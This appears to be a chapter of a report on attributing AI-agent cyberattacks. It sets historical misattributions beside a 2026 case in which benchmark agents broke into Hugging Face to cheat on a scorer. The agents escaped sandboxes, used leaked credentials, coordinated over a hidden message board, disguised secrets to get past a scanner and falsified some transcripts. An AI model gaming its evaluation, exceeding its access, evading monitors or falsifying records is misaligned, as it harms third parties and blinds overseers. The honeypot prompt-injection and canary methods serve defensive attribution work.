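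The login belonged to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the control system. He was on holiday in Russia when the water district asked him to check some data, so he connected from there. His username was in the log beside the Russian address, but nobody called him until federal investigators got involved. The investigators announced on November 22 that they had found no evidence of an intrusion, and the pump was found to have failed for ordinary mechanical reasons. A Senate subcommittee reviewed the case in 2012 and found that almost nothing in the first reports was right except that a pump had burned out. Homeland Security officials defended their report by telling the subcommittee that it was supposed to generate interest and had done so.

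The analysts made up a connection between two real events, a foreign login and a pump failure. The five months between the events should have made the analysts more careful.

On the morning of July 8, 2015, United Airlines grounded its flights because of a computer problem. At 11:32 the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading, and at about the same time the *Wall Street Journal*'s website went down. The evening before, someone using a Twitter account associated with the hacker collective Anonymous had wondered whether the next day would be bad for Wall Street. Many people suspected a coordinated attack. FBI Director James Comey told senators that day that the FBI did not like coincidences but saw no sign of an attack.

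United blamed a faulty router. The exchange had begun installing new trading software the previous evening, and the gateways customers connect through were not configured to match it. An attempt to fix this before the market opened caused further problems. Trading resumed after about three and a half hours, and the exchange published its explanation the next day. It could do this quickly because its engineers knew what they had changed. No evidence has emerged that the three failures were connected. Large organisations often have computer failures, so several well-known ones will sometimes have them on the same day.

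### The flash crash

On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as fast. One early rumour was that a trader had typed "billion" instead of "million". Officials also considered whether a cyberattack was the cause, and a White House adviser said three days later that there was no evidence of one.

The two main US market regulators published their findings that September. They found that a fund company had wanted to protect itself against falling prices by selling 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. They did not name the company, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed. Its program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers hold contracts for very short periods, bought some of the contracts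 and soon began selling them back and forth to each other. This increased the volume, so the fund company's program sold faster. Prices steadied after the exchange automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. On this account, there was no attack, and each program had worked roughly as its owner intended.

In April 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with fraud and market manipulation. They alleged that he had contributed to the 2010 flash crash by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, in order to mislead other traders. His program had placed large sell orders above the market price and kept moving them so that nobody could accept them. According to the complaint, these made up 20–29% of all visible sell orders on the day of the crash. Sarao does not appear in the regulators' 2010 report. An anonymous trader who had studied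 the market data tipped off the authorities.

Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement. The plea established that he had manipulated the market, but not how much he contributed to the crash. He had switched off his program a few minutes before the steepest part of the fall, and had used similar tactics on many other days without causing a crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin reconstructed the market in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* and thought it highly unlikely that his spoofing had caused the crash. They put more weight on the big sale and the already unsettled market. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen instead emphasized a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets in line.

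Prosecutors had alleged only that Sarao contributed to the crash, which is compatible with much of this research. If false orders made the market more fragile and an honest sale then set off the crash, "attack" and "malfunction" are both partly right, and there may be no correct way to divide the blame between them.

### The Morris worm

On the evening of November 2, 1988, computers across the early Internet began to slow down and stop. Administrators found unfamiliar programs multiplying on their machines, and some warned that they were under attack. They could reasonably fear that the intruder meant to destroy data or shut down the network.

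Programmers who took apart the Morris worm in the days after its release in 1988 found nothing in it designed to damage files. Its author was Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University. According to the federal appeals court that reviewed his case in 1991, he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in computer security with a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and he meant it to spread widely without attracting attention. To avoid filling any machine with copies, the worm checked whether one was already there. Administrators could have blocked it by making their computers always report a copy, so Morris programmed it to copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same machine, so it made far more copies than he expected. By the usual estimate, it infected about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the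 Internet.

*The New York Times* named Morris within three days, partly because a friend let slip his initials to a reporter. Earlier versions of the worm in his files at Cornell supported the identification, and Morris admitted at his trial that he had written it. He argued on appeal that the prosecution also had to prove he had intended to cause harm. The judges ruled that, under the law at the time, the only intent the prosecution had to prove was the intent to access the computers without authorisation.

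Morris therefore released the worm deliberately but did not intend most of what it did. Of these cases, this is the closest to an agent that recklessly pursues a task, except that the recklessness was Morris's, since the worm followed its instructions exactly.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | First belief | What was true | Time to correction | What settled it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stuxnet | Unreliable centrifuges | State sabotage | About 3 years | Values in the code that matched the centrifuges |
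| Fast16 | Probably faulty simulation software | Sabotage, probably by a state | About 20 years | Analysis of the code |
| Horizon | Dishonest sub-postmasters | Software faults | About 20 years | Internal error logs, engineers' and experts' evidence |
| Illinois pump | Russian hackers | Worn-out pump, contractor on holiday | 2 weeks | A conversation with the contractor |
| July 2015 outages | Possible coordinated attack | Unrelated technical faults | Hours to a day | The companies' own technical records |
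| Flash crash | Typing error or cyberattack | Automated selling in a fragile market, plus some manipulation | 5 months, then revised after 5 years | Trading records; Sarao's share is still in dispute |
| Morris worm | Hostile attack | Experiment that got out of control | Days | Analysis of the code, a friend's slip, Morris's admission |

Nobody can calculate an error rate from this table. Its cases are famous, most of them because somebody eventually discovered the mistake. The table omits attacks that still pass for faults, as it would have omitted fast16 before 2026. It also omits the many thousands of breakdowns and break-ins that people diagnosed correctly on the first day. These omissions make the correction times unreliable too.

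### What carries over to AI agents

The centrifuges at Natanz were known to be unreliable, so the damage Stuxnet caused could be mistaken for ordinary faults. Sabotage by an AI agent might be misread in the same way, because agents misread instructions and delete the wrong files often enough that an operator can explain almost anything they do as a mistake. The clue at Natanz was an unusual number of failures in one part of the plant, which only someone who knew the usual number could recognise. Companies that don't record how often their agents fail in ordinary use will find it hard to spot a change.

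Engineers often check for a fault by repeating the work on another machine. The fast16 case shows that this can fail if the attacker has reached that machine too. A company that asks a second copy of the same model to review a suspicious agent's work could have a similar problem, since both copies may share the same flaw or goal.

The Illinois analysts could have avoided an embarrassing mistake by calling the man whose username was in the log. The equivalent step for an AI agent is to ask the company that runs the model which account was active at the time. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI made the connection itself, but a victim who does not know which company to ask cannot count on that.

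Horizon is the most worrying precedent, because an AI developer may be in much the same position as the Post Office. The developer holds the records, understands the system better than anyone outside, and has a commercial interest in who or what is blamed. It might prefer to accuse a customer of misuse or to describe the AI's deliberate behaviour as a bug. A customer accused of ordering an attack would struggle to disprove it without the transcript. Complaints from many customers would help, as they did for the sub-postmasters, but only if somebody outside the company collects them.

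Other methods that worked in these cases may not work on agents. Analysts could identify Stuxnet's target because its makers had written the centrifuges' frequencies into the code. Analysts cannot read a model's targets from its weights in this way, and the same model may write a harmless program for one customer and attack another. Engineers who understand an ordinary software fault can also usually reproduce it by recreating the conditions, but an agent may behave differently on two runs that start identically.

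Investigators of the older cases also had people to ask. Mimlitz could explain why he had logged in from Russia, Morris could explain what he had meant the worm to do, and officials who knew about the Stuxnet operation eventually talked to a reporter. If an AI agent attacks on its own initiative, no person made the decision, so nobody can explain the decision in the same way.

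## Tracing an attacking AI agent to whoever ran it

Even if nobody ordered an AI agent to attack, somebody started it, and that operator is the most likely to have the transcript. In the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, the operator was OpenAI, which found out partly by luck.

### What Hugging Face knew

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous agent system that took many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, a pattern that suggested the attacker was a machine. By then the company had removed the intruder and replaced the stolen credentials, but it did not know which model had powered the agents. It thought it could be a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.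 On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker only as an AI agent.

Network traffic was a poor guide to the operator because the agents had worked through other people's systems. According to Hugging Face's later reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents first took over a sandbox that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left exposed, and then used it as a base for the whole campaign. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Anyone who only followed the connections back would have arrived at the Modal customer. But while fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' own logs from the sandbox, and it used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions they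 took between July 9 and 13.

The intrusion partly succeeded. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to a cluster of machines. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to be about hacking benchmarks, and Hugging Face found no tampering with public models.

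The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and both companies concluded that they broke in to cheat on it. This was not a takeover attempt, and nothing published suggests that the agents wanted lasting power over anyone, although some started collecting access and credentials for the group instead of for their own tasks.

### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

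OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a customer, asking on July 17 whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this enquiry to July 16, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

On July 19 a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving credentials in its research systems. Responders connected the activity to an ExploitGym run and began to shut the test down that afternoon. They had no reason yet to suspect that Hugging Face was involved, because the alert was about a different attack, in which agents had broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure. If the agents had stopped on July 13, when they lost access to Hugging Face, OpenAI might not have started investigating when it did.

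The investigation led to an account on an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The account belonged to a user whose credentials had leaked, and the agents had used it to store tools and stolen data. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had saved from the account and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own intruder. It also told OpenAI that it had found the same storage account in its own investigation, along with the hostname (network name) of an OpenAI server. The server ran Artifactory, a program that supplied the sandboxed agents with software packages.

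An unrelated attacker was very unlikely to match all three clues, although none was conclusive alone. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where a criminal could also have found them. A second intruder could have used the leaked storage account. The hostname pointed more directly to OpenAI, but somebody could have planted it. OpenAI could check the clues against its agents' transcripts, and it publicly acknowledged its role on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026).

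The evidence has become much stronger since then. OpenAI has published a chronology that dates the main steps to the minute. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) used more than a thousand transcripts shared by OpenAI and concluded that about 700 agents took part in the attack. However, agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. The security company HiddenLayer points out that the agents also stored tools in public Hugging Face repositories, so some of the evidence was outside OpenAI's control.

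OpenAI was also sure its agents were responsible before it knew exactly which ones. In July it pointed to GPT-5.6 Sol and an unidentified "pre-release model". By August it had concluded that an internal research model, never meant for release, had done most of the work and that GPT-5.6 Sol had played a smaller part.

Law enforcement had no visible role in tracing the agent to its operator. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that the FBI declined to comment. As in the myNetwork case, the operator made the connection after it noticed trouble in its own systems. The tracing therefore depended on the operator, which might never have noticed the trouble if it had been careless and would have kept quiet if it had been criminal.

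### The signals OpenAI missed

OpenAI's agents had been misusing Artifactory for months. In May, an agent that was missing a file left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Others found the note and began leaving messages too, using the server as a message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that in late May an internal team observed an agent using the board, as well as some forbidden internet access. The people leading the July response did not know how significant this was.

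On June 27 a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a search across a network for services that accept connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They also saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

Late on July 4, heavy use by the agents knocked Artifactory offline. The next day responders found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that somebody had gained administrator control of the server. They shut it down, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the server with the known flaw blocked, and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on July 7. By July 8 the agents had got back on the internet through a different flaw.

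The responders knew on June 27 that agents were responsible, but OpenAI seems to have treated the problem mainly as a server weakness. After engineers fixed the server, OpenAI ran the same kind of test again with agents that were just as determined to get out. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

These signals could also have helped with attribution. OpenAI had found its own hacking agents in control of a server only eleven days before Hugging Face described a swarm of agents that seemed to be built on a security-research harness. It still took four days to connect the two, and the stolen credentials were the only reason the connection was made.

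OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought, which it was not using on these evaluations, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim may be optimistic, since the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

### Connecting what the victim and the provider see

Hugging Face could describe what the intruder had done but could not tell which company to ask about it. Even the right company would struggle to find the matching conversation from a complaint that "an AI attacked us on Saturday", because its logs hold millions of conversations. Ordinary investigation with payment records and court orders can link the victim's evidence to the company's logs, but Chocron and colleagues consider it too slow for large numbers of incidents.

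Their solution is to plant a canary, a piece of distinctive content, where the agent will read it. An authorised body, such as a police force or a website's abuse team, records when the agent reads the canary, then asks each provider to search its logs from around that time. If the canary appears in the text that one customer's agent sent to the model, the provider has found the account. The provider does not share other customers' conversations outside the company.

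The simplest canary is an unusual string, such as an invented reference number in a support message. It works well if the operator isn't trying to hide, but an operator who is trying to hide can remove the string by having a program rewrite everything before the model reads it. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues use properties of the content that are harder to remove, such as a caller's mood or the purpose and layout of a web page. Many innocent conversations contain an angry caller, so the investigators plant several properties at once and look for the combination.

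The investigators secretly choose *k* of *n* possible properties, and the provider reports any session in which it detects at least *m* of those *k*. In the tests with conversations, *n* was 30, which gives 142,506 combinations if *k* is 5. An operator who knows the full list but not the selection can be certain of avoiding a report only by suppressing *n* − *m* + 1 properties, which is 28 of the 30 if *m* is 3. Suppressing that many would also remove much of the information the agent needs to do its job.

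Chocron and colleagues tested the method on synthetic conversations, web pages and hacking exercises. The providers' detectors would have to recognise planted properties even after someone tried to evade detection through general rephrasing, or through targeted rewriting with knowledge of the full list. In every row below, the investigators had planted five properties.

| Setting | Matches required | Found, no evasion | Found after rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
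| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting nearly defeated the method in conversations, which are short and show each property in only a few places. Planting nine properties instead of five raised the detection rate after rewriting to 84.7%, though the threshold was also different. Rewriting also hurts the attacker. It removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers from the conversations, and in one set of hacking exercises it cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17%.

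Even a low rate of false matches flags many innocent sessions when the search is large. If 100,000 sessions are active during the search period, a rate of 1.5% produces 1,500 innocent matches. A stricter rule for conversations, requiring six matches out of nine, lowers the rate to 0.2%, but it still flags 200 innocent sessions and misses about a fifth of the guilty ones. Chocron and colleagues therefore expect providers to produce a ranked list of candidates for people to review. Exact strings are much better evidence. In the tests, a search recovered every planted code that reached the model unaltered.

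These results may not carry over to real attacks. The hacking agent used a small model on fifteen exercises built for the study, and the false-match rate for that setting comes from only 150 sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detectors more text to analyze.

### Tracing an attack that has already ended

Investigators can't plant a canary for an agent that has stopped, but Chocron and colleagues also count as a canary any sufficiently long piece of the agent's input that is unique within the search period. A victim's systems produce many such strings in normal operation, including odd file names, error messages and temporary passwords. If the agent read one, it probably passed it to the model, and the model's provider may have a copy linked to a time and an account.

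The stolen credentials in the Hugging Face case happened to serve much the same purpose, because both companies had the same unusual strings. Victims who suspect an agent should therefore keep exact copies of what their servers sent to the intruder and of the commands the servers received. They should also contact providers quickly, because providers keep logs for a limited time.

A provider has to search its own research systems as well as its customer accounts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal OpenAI test, so OpenAI could have searched every customer account and honestly reported that it had found nothing.

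### Agent identifiers

An agent could instead carry an identifier, a label on its requests that names either the operator or a record the operator can look up. This would help with honest mistakes, such as a badly configured price-monitoring agent. It would do little against an agent that breaks in with somebody else's password, as OpenAI's agents did. Chocron and colleagues deliberately avoid requiring operators to register their agents or identify themselves all the time.

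Identifiers may be more valuable inside the company that runs the agents. OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same Artifactory credential, so nobody could tell from the credential alone which run had sent a request. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads after the July outage. On the message board, each agent went by a name taken from the test item it was working on, such as PHASEONE10841. Wijk and colleagues use these names to describe what particular agents did, but one agent could easily have used another's name.

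Researchers have also developed watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's output, and fingerprints, which identify a model from its responses. Chocron and colleagues reject both for this purpose because they identify the model, not the account. Identifying the model would sometimes be enough, however. Only a few people at OpenAI used the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so anyone who could recognise it would have known whom to contact. Recognising GPT-5.6 Sol would have left a very large number of customers who might have been responsible.

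### Where the trail ends

All these methods depend on a company that runs the model and keeps logs. There is no such company when an operator downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately. Hugging Face did this for its own investigation after commercial models refused to process the attack data, and it saw an advantage in keeping sensitive data on its own systems. An attacker would get the same privacy, so investigators would have to rely on rented servers, payments and human sources, as they do with human hackers. If the operator pays another company to run the open-weight model, that company may have the necessary logs, but investigators would have many such companies to ask.

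A stolen account can make the search appear to succeed. The provider finds the session and the account, but the account's owner may be another victim, like the woman in Arkansas whose computer George used in Lin's example. OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in one public dataset, so an agent might not need human help to get an account with a model provider. Before accusing the owner, the provider would have to check where the requests came from and whether the session fits the owner's usual activity.

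In the most worrying case, thieves or an agent trying to escape control could copy a commercial model's weights to machines that its developer does not run. A fingerprint might then correctly identify the model even though the developer's logs contained no trace of the attack. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this apart from a developer hiding its own agent's behaviour. The developer's records of who had access to the weights would matter more than its conversation records, although a sufficiently capable agent might have tampered with both. OpenAI has reported no theft of weights in the July incident, and it moved the research model's weights to restricted storage afterwards.

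Chocron and colleagues assume throughout that the provider is honest. Hugging Face had to rely on the same assumption, because the company that could confirm the match was also responsible for the attack. OpenAI confirmed the match within a day of finding the credentials, but a denial would have been risky because Hugging Face already had the hostname and the storage account in its own evidence.

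## Signs that a machine, not a person, carried out the attack

Before tracing starts, or if it fails, the victim of a break-in has only a record of what the intruder did. Hugging Face concluded from such a record that an AI agent had attacked it, before it knew whose agent it was. To reach that conclusion, investigators have to rule out a person typing the commands. They also have to rule out an ordinary script, a program that follows steps its author fixed in advance, because scripts such as the Morris worm broke into computers long before AI agents existed.

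### Speed, parallel work and rest

The most detailed account from a victim is Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). It groups the agents' roughly 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13, averaging nearly three a minute for four and a half days. According to a commentary by the IT company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the actions fell on Saturday, July 11, an average of one every 11 seconds, day and night.

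No single person could enter a command every 12 seconds or so for 24 hours. A team with ten people on duty at a time could, because each would only have to enter one about every two minutes. A script could do it easily, since ordinary scanning programs send requests much faster than this. Speed is better evidence when each action depends on the result of the one before. Scripts are fast because they don't have to understand the replies they get, but people need time to read them. An intruder that responds sensibly to an unfamiliar error message in two seconds is probably an AI agent.

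Slowness doesn't point to a person, however. An agent can wait between actions, or the setting may hide its speed. The myNetwork agent argued in a comment thread, where nobody expects an instant reply, and Demir took it for a human.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked in parallel from many short-lived sandboxes. Criminal groups work in parallel too, and one criminal can rent a hundred servers and run the same script on each. Parallel activity is also a poor guide to the number of attackers. Redwood Research reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had found the message board, though not all of them joined the attack. According to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an outside investigator had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had started several helpers.

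Rob T. Lee, who wrote about the intrusion for SANS, a security training organisation, observes that an attacker of this kind doesn't pause between phases or tire of failed attempts. People also need sleep, so an unbroken record of activity would help to rule out a lone person, but not a script or a team working shifts. Investigators would need the time of every action to establish that the record is unbroken. Daily totals aren't enough, since the agents took only 1,135 actions on July 10, which leaves room for many quiet hours. Gaps don't rule out an agent, since it may be waiting for a slow program to finish or for its operator to approve a step.

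### Getting around unexpected obstacles

*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's statement that "Most actions went nowhere". A long run of failures is normal for scripts as well, and password-guessing programs fail almost every time. But when a script meets an obstacle that its author did not foresee, it stops or repeats the same useless step, while an agent can look for another way.

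The agents that attacked Hugging Face repeatedly worked around obstacles. They first tried to make one of its servers fetch cloud credentials from a web address, but the server accepted only approved addresses. According to Elastic, a security company, they then pointed the server at files on its own disk. The address restriction did not apply to local files, so the agents obtained secret access keys and some of the server's source code. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026), a short note on the timeline of the same name, describes another workaround. When the system that translates website names into numerical addresses got in the way, an agent altered Python's networking code so that it always used one fixed address.

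The most elaborate example comes from Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (September 2026), which analyzes material the agents left on public websites. At first the agents could load web pages but could not submit forms or send data. They got around this mainly with a link-shortening service. They hid fragments of code in almost a million shortened links, each containing the address of the next, and used other online services to run the code, including a screenshot service that opened pages in its own browser. It is hard to imagine anyone writing a script in advance for these particular restrictions.

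Hugging Face wrote that a capable human attacker could have found and exploited the same flaws in its systems. Investigators need to find both adaptation, which helps rule out a script, and speed, which helps rule out a person, in the same stretch of activity. Otherwise, if a skilled hacker invents each workaround and then lets a script run it thousands of times, they could mistake the hacker for an agent.

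To tell a machine from a human attacker, investigators can count how many different workarounds the intruder tried, and how quickly. Swarm traces decoded more than 80,000 payloads (pieces of attack code) and found that the agents had packed them in hundreds of different formats. A human team would normally write one tool for this and share it. Hundreds of formats suggest that many authors each started from scratch, which fits Hugging Face's observation that the agents had to rebuild their tools in every new sandbox. Some ordinary malware also changes its packaging to avoid detection, but it usually follows a fixed recipe that analysts can work out.

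### Strange mistakes

Hugging Face's responders also noticed behaviour that would be odd in a careful human hacker. According to Elastic, the agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, sometimes within seconds, and followed expert exploits with malformed or pointless commands. They also left encryption keys behind and produced large amounts of incoherent text.

Most of these signs have other explanations. Two criminals who share a stolen account may repeat each other's work, and a buggy script may fail to detect that it has succeeded. A novice who downloads an expert's exploit may run it perfectly and then mistype the next command. People also leave evidence behind, as the Olympic Destroyer attackers did when they forgot to forge a header. Elastic therefore advises security teams to use these signs as context for other alerts and not to block anything based on them alone.

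Traces of the agents' assignment are more distinctive. The agents' searches and commands contained task numbers and other text from hacking benchmarks, and they were using a company's production servers to solve the benchmark problems. Few criminals would have a reason to do that. But a human who wanted to blame an AI company could easily copy such text from a public benchmark. Such traces are also unlikely to appear in other cases, because most attackers, human or not, are not working on a benchmark.

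Language models sometimes "hallucinate", or present invented information as fact. During an intrusion, this could lead an agent to try a password that never existed. Password-guessing scripts do this constantly, so the attempt alone does not show that the intruder was an AI. Stronger evidence would be an intruder that carried on as though the login had worked, or recorded a success that the victim's logs contradicted.

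Invented material also makes the investigation harder. Lee reports that Hugging Face's logs were full of agents' monologues and benchmark code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. The responders could not tell this code from real rootkits and rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face wrote of separating the genuine impact from "decoy activity", which sounds like deliberate distraction. Lee describes an adversary that fabricates evidence without meaning to. If some of the supposed decoys were hallucinations, an investigator who treated them as deception would overestimate how well the attacker had planned.

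### Explanatory text in commands

Knostic's *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team* describes comments in the logs that read like an agent's reasoning. These suggest that a machine carried out the attack, since most hackers don't leave explanations of their plans in a victim's logs. But human programmers also comment their code, and a criminal who asks a chatbot for a script will usually get one with explanatory comments, so it may be that an AI wrote the script and a person ran it.

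An explanation is much better evidence of an AI's involvement if it refers to something that has just happened. A comment that one route is blocked, followed by a sensible plan for trying another, can't have come from a script written in advance. The style of the comments is weaker evidence. Swarm traces found that one agent had labelled the servers and credentials it could use "LOOT", a word one might expect from a human hacker.

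The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also lists parallel execution, invented log entries and repeated actions as signs of an AI attacker. Its list should not count as independent confirmation of the others, because all of them rest mainly on the Hugging Face intrusion. Nobody knows yet how typical those agents were, and newer models will probably make fewer silly mistakes.

These signs are harder to rely on for companies whose customers use agents themselves. Knostic notes that legitimate use of Hugging Face by agents resembles an attack. An honest customer's agent may also send bursts of requests, fail often and retry in strange ways. The signs are therefore more useful for describing an attack that investigators have already found than for finding one.

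### Decoys that test whether an intruder is an AI

Defenders can also test intruders with a honeypot, a decoy system. It has no legitimate users, so anyone who tries to break in is suspicious. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, built one for AI agents and described it in *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024). It imitates a server that accepts logins over SSH, the standard way to control a computer remotely, and Palisade deployed it on ten internet addresses in various countries.

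The decoy contains prompt injections, which an ordinary script can't understand and so won't follow. A curious person might follow them, so the decoy also measures how quickly the intruder replies. An intruder that follows an injected instruction faster than a person could read it and type an answer is very probably an AI agent.

After three months, *Hunting for AI Hackers* reported 7,584,034 interactions. Seven intruders had passed only the prompt-injection test, and one had passed both tests. *LLM Agent Honeypot* reported a slightly later count of 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents, or about one in a million. By June 2026, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard showed 16,629,593 interactions.

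The early counts almost certainly understate how common AI attackers are now, because agents have become far more capable since then. The counts may have been too low even at the time. The decoy detects only agents that obey the planted text, and it mostly attracts simple scripts that attack every server they find. Someone paying for an advanced agent may prefer more valuable targets. No one knows the true identity of the eight suspects, so the project can't calculate how often its tests are wrong.

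A similar experiment used a fake website with hidden instructions and false credentials in the page's code. daily.dev's *Catching AI Red Teamers in the Wild* reports that within hours the site had received 58 requests over 19 minutes from one exit point of the Tor network. The visitor switched between several tools, found the false credentials and changed strategy partway through. The requests came in bursts, perhaps because a model was working out its next step between them. The visitor was probably an agent, but a person could easily make three requests a minute. Many people can also share a Tor exit, so the requests may have come from more than one visitor.

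Decoys may become a common defence. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) proposes a range of defences that exploit the weaknesses of language models, and Lee recommends filling networks with false credentials because agents can't easily tell them from real ones. However, taking false credentials is weaker evidence of a machine than obeying planted instructions is, because human intruders fall for false credentials too.

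If an intruder ignores planted text, investigators learn very little. Developers train models to resist prompt injection, and agents don't obey everything they read. The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried on despite a clear warning that the data was sensitive, according to Swarm traces. An agent that suspected a trap could also avoid responding. A human could pass for a machine by using a prepared program to follow the planted instruction, although few hackers have had a reason to do so yet.

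There seem to be no published error rates for telling human intruders from AI agents in real attacks. The detection rates from Chocron and colleagues' canary experiments are for matching an agent to its provider's logs, which is a different problem. A proper study would need many break-ins by people, scripts and agents against the same systems, judged by analysts who did not know which was which. Until someone runs such a study, an investigator who claims to be 95% sure from behaviour alone has no measured error rate to support that figure.

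### Machine attacks that people ordered

Even if investigators could identify an agent with certainty, they would know only who carried out the actions. Two campaigns show that this can reveal little about who was in control.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which suspected Chinese state hackers used Claude Code. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, often making several requests a second, while people stepped in for a few important decisions. Claude also sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. A victim could therefore have found superhuman speed and invented results in an operation that people had planned.

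The percentage measures how much of the work the AI did, not how much control it had. A person who chooses the targets and approves the data theft may do only a small part of the work, but the campaign would not happen without them.

The second case involved even less human effort. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), by UT Austin RSOC, a security centre for Texas universities and state agencies, summarises an analysis by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A Chinese-speaking hacker connected a DeepSeek model to a freely available agent program and sent it one instruction over Telegram. The agent later started a file server in its own home directory by mistake, which publicly exposed the entire session log.

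According to the log, the agent first attacked servers that ran Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found that their settings did not allow the automatic login it needed and wrote that it was "stuck". Without being told to change targets, it then compared how widely people used ten families of products and searched GitHub for popular new attack code. It chose n8n, an automation program, because an exploit for it looked "extremely promising". The n8n forms also required a login, so this attempt failed.

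This kind of adaptation distinguishes an agent from a script. Anyone who saw only the second half of the log might have concluded that the AI was choosing victims for its own reasons, when it was choosing them to carry out a hacker's instruction.

The campaign attacked more than 460 targets, but the agent broke into none of them by itself. The hacker personally broke into the three confirmed victims' systems through a flaw in a Citrix product. An investigator who correctly linked one of these victims to the campaign but assumed that the agent had done everything would have been wrong about who carried out that break-in.

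The Telegram message never passed through any victim's systems. The less an operator does after starting an agent, the fewer human traces the victim can find, so a lack of such traces is not evidence that the agent acted without orders. Hugging Face now writes that no human directed the individual steps of the intrusion it suffered. It could not have determined from its own server logs whether somebody had given the order at the start.

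## Telling a goal-directed attack from a malfunction, a hijacking or misuse

Once investigators know that an AI agent carried out an attack, they still have to explain why. The agent may have malfunctioned, followed instructions that an outsider planted, obeyed a malicious operator, taken reckless shortcuts in a legitimate task, or pursued a goal that nobody gave it. It helps to ask first whether the attack had an aim, because a malfunction has none.

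### Marks of a goal

A goal here means an outcome that helps predict what a system does. Investigators can look for one without deciding whether an AI wants things the way people do.

The clearest sign of a goal-directed attack is that the attacker keeps pursuing the same end by different means. During the Hugging Face intrusion, a security scanner began to reject files that contained a stolen database token, and an agent decided to disguise part of the token so that the scanner would miss it. A faulty program can also keep trying, but it is unlikely to happen on a change that gets past that particular scanner.

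Goal-directed systems also choose targets that help them reach their goal. Hugging Face was an odd target for agents whose task was to exploit flaws in other programs. The choice makes sense only because the agents were trying to learn how the automated scorer of their benchmark, ExploitGym, worked, and thought Hugging Face might hold clues. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its peak hour, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer.

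An attack that is a means to a goal should stop when it can no longer serve that goal. One coordinating agent pursued an attack on Hugging Face's network in case the network also ran the programs the agents had to break into. The agents it sent to check found no connection, and it then seemed to stop pursuing the attack. This is weak evidence, because the coordinating agent's transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget instead.

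Concealment can also give investigators a clue to an agent's goal if the agent hides only what would defeat that goal and leaves the rest in view. Lost or garbled records don't count as such a clue, because crashes produce them too.
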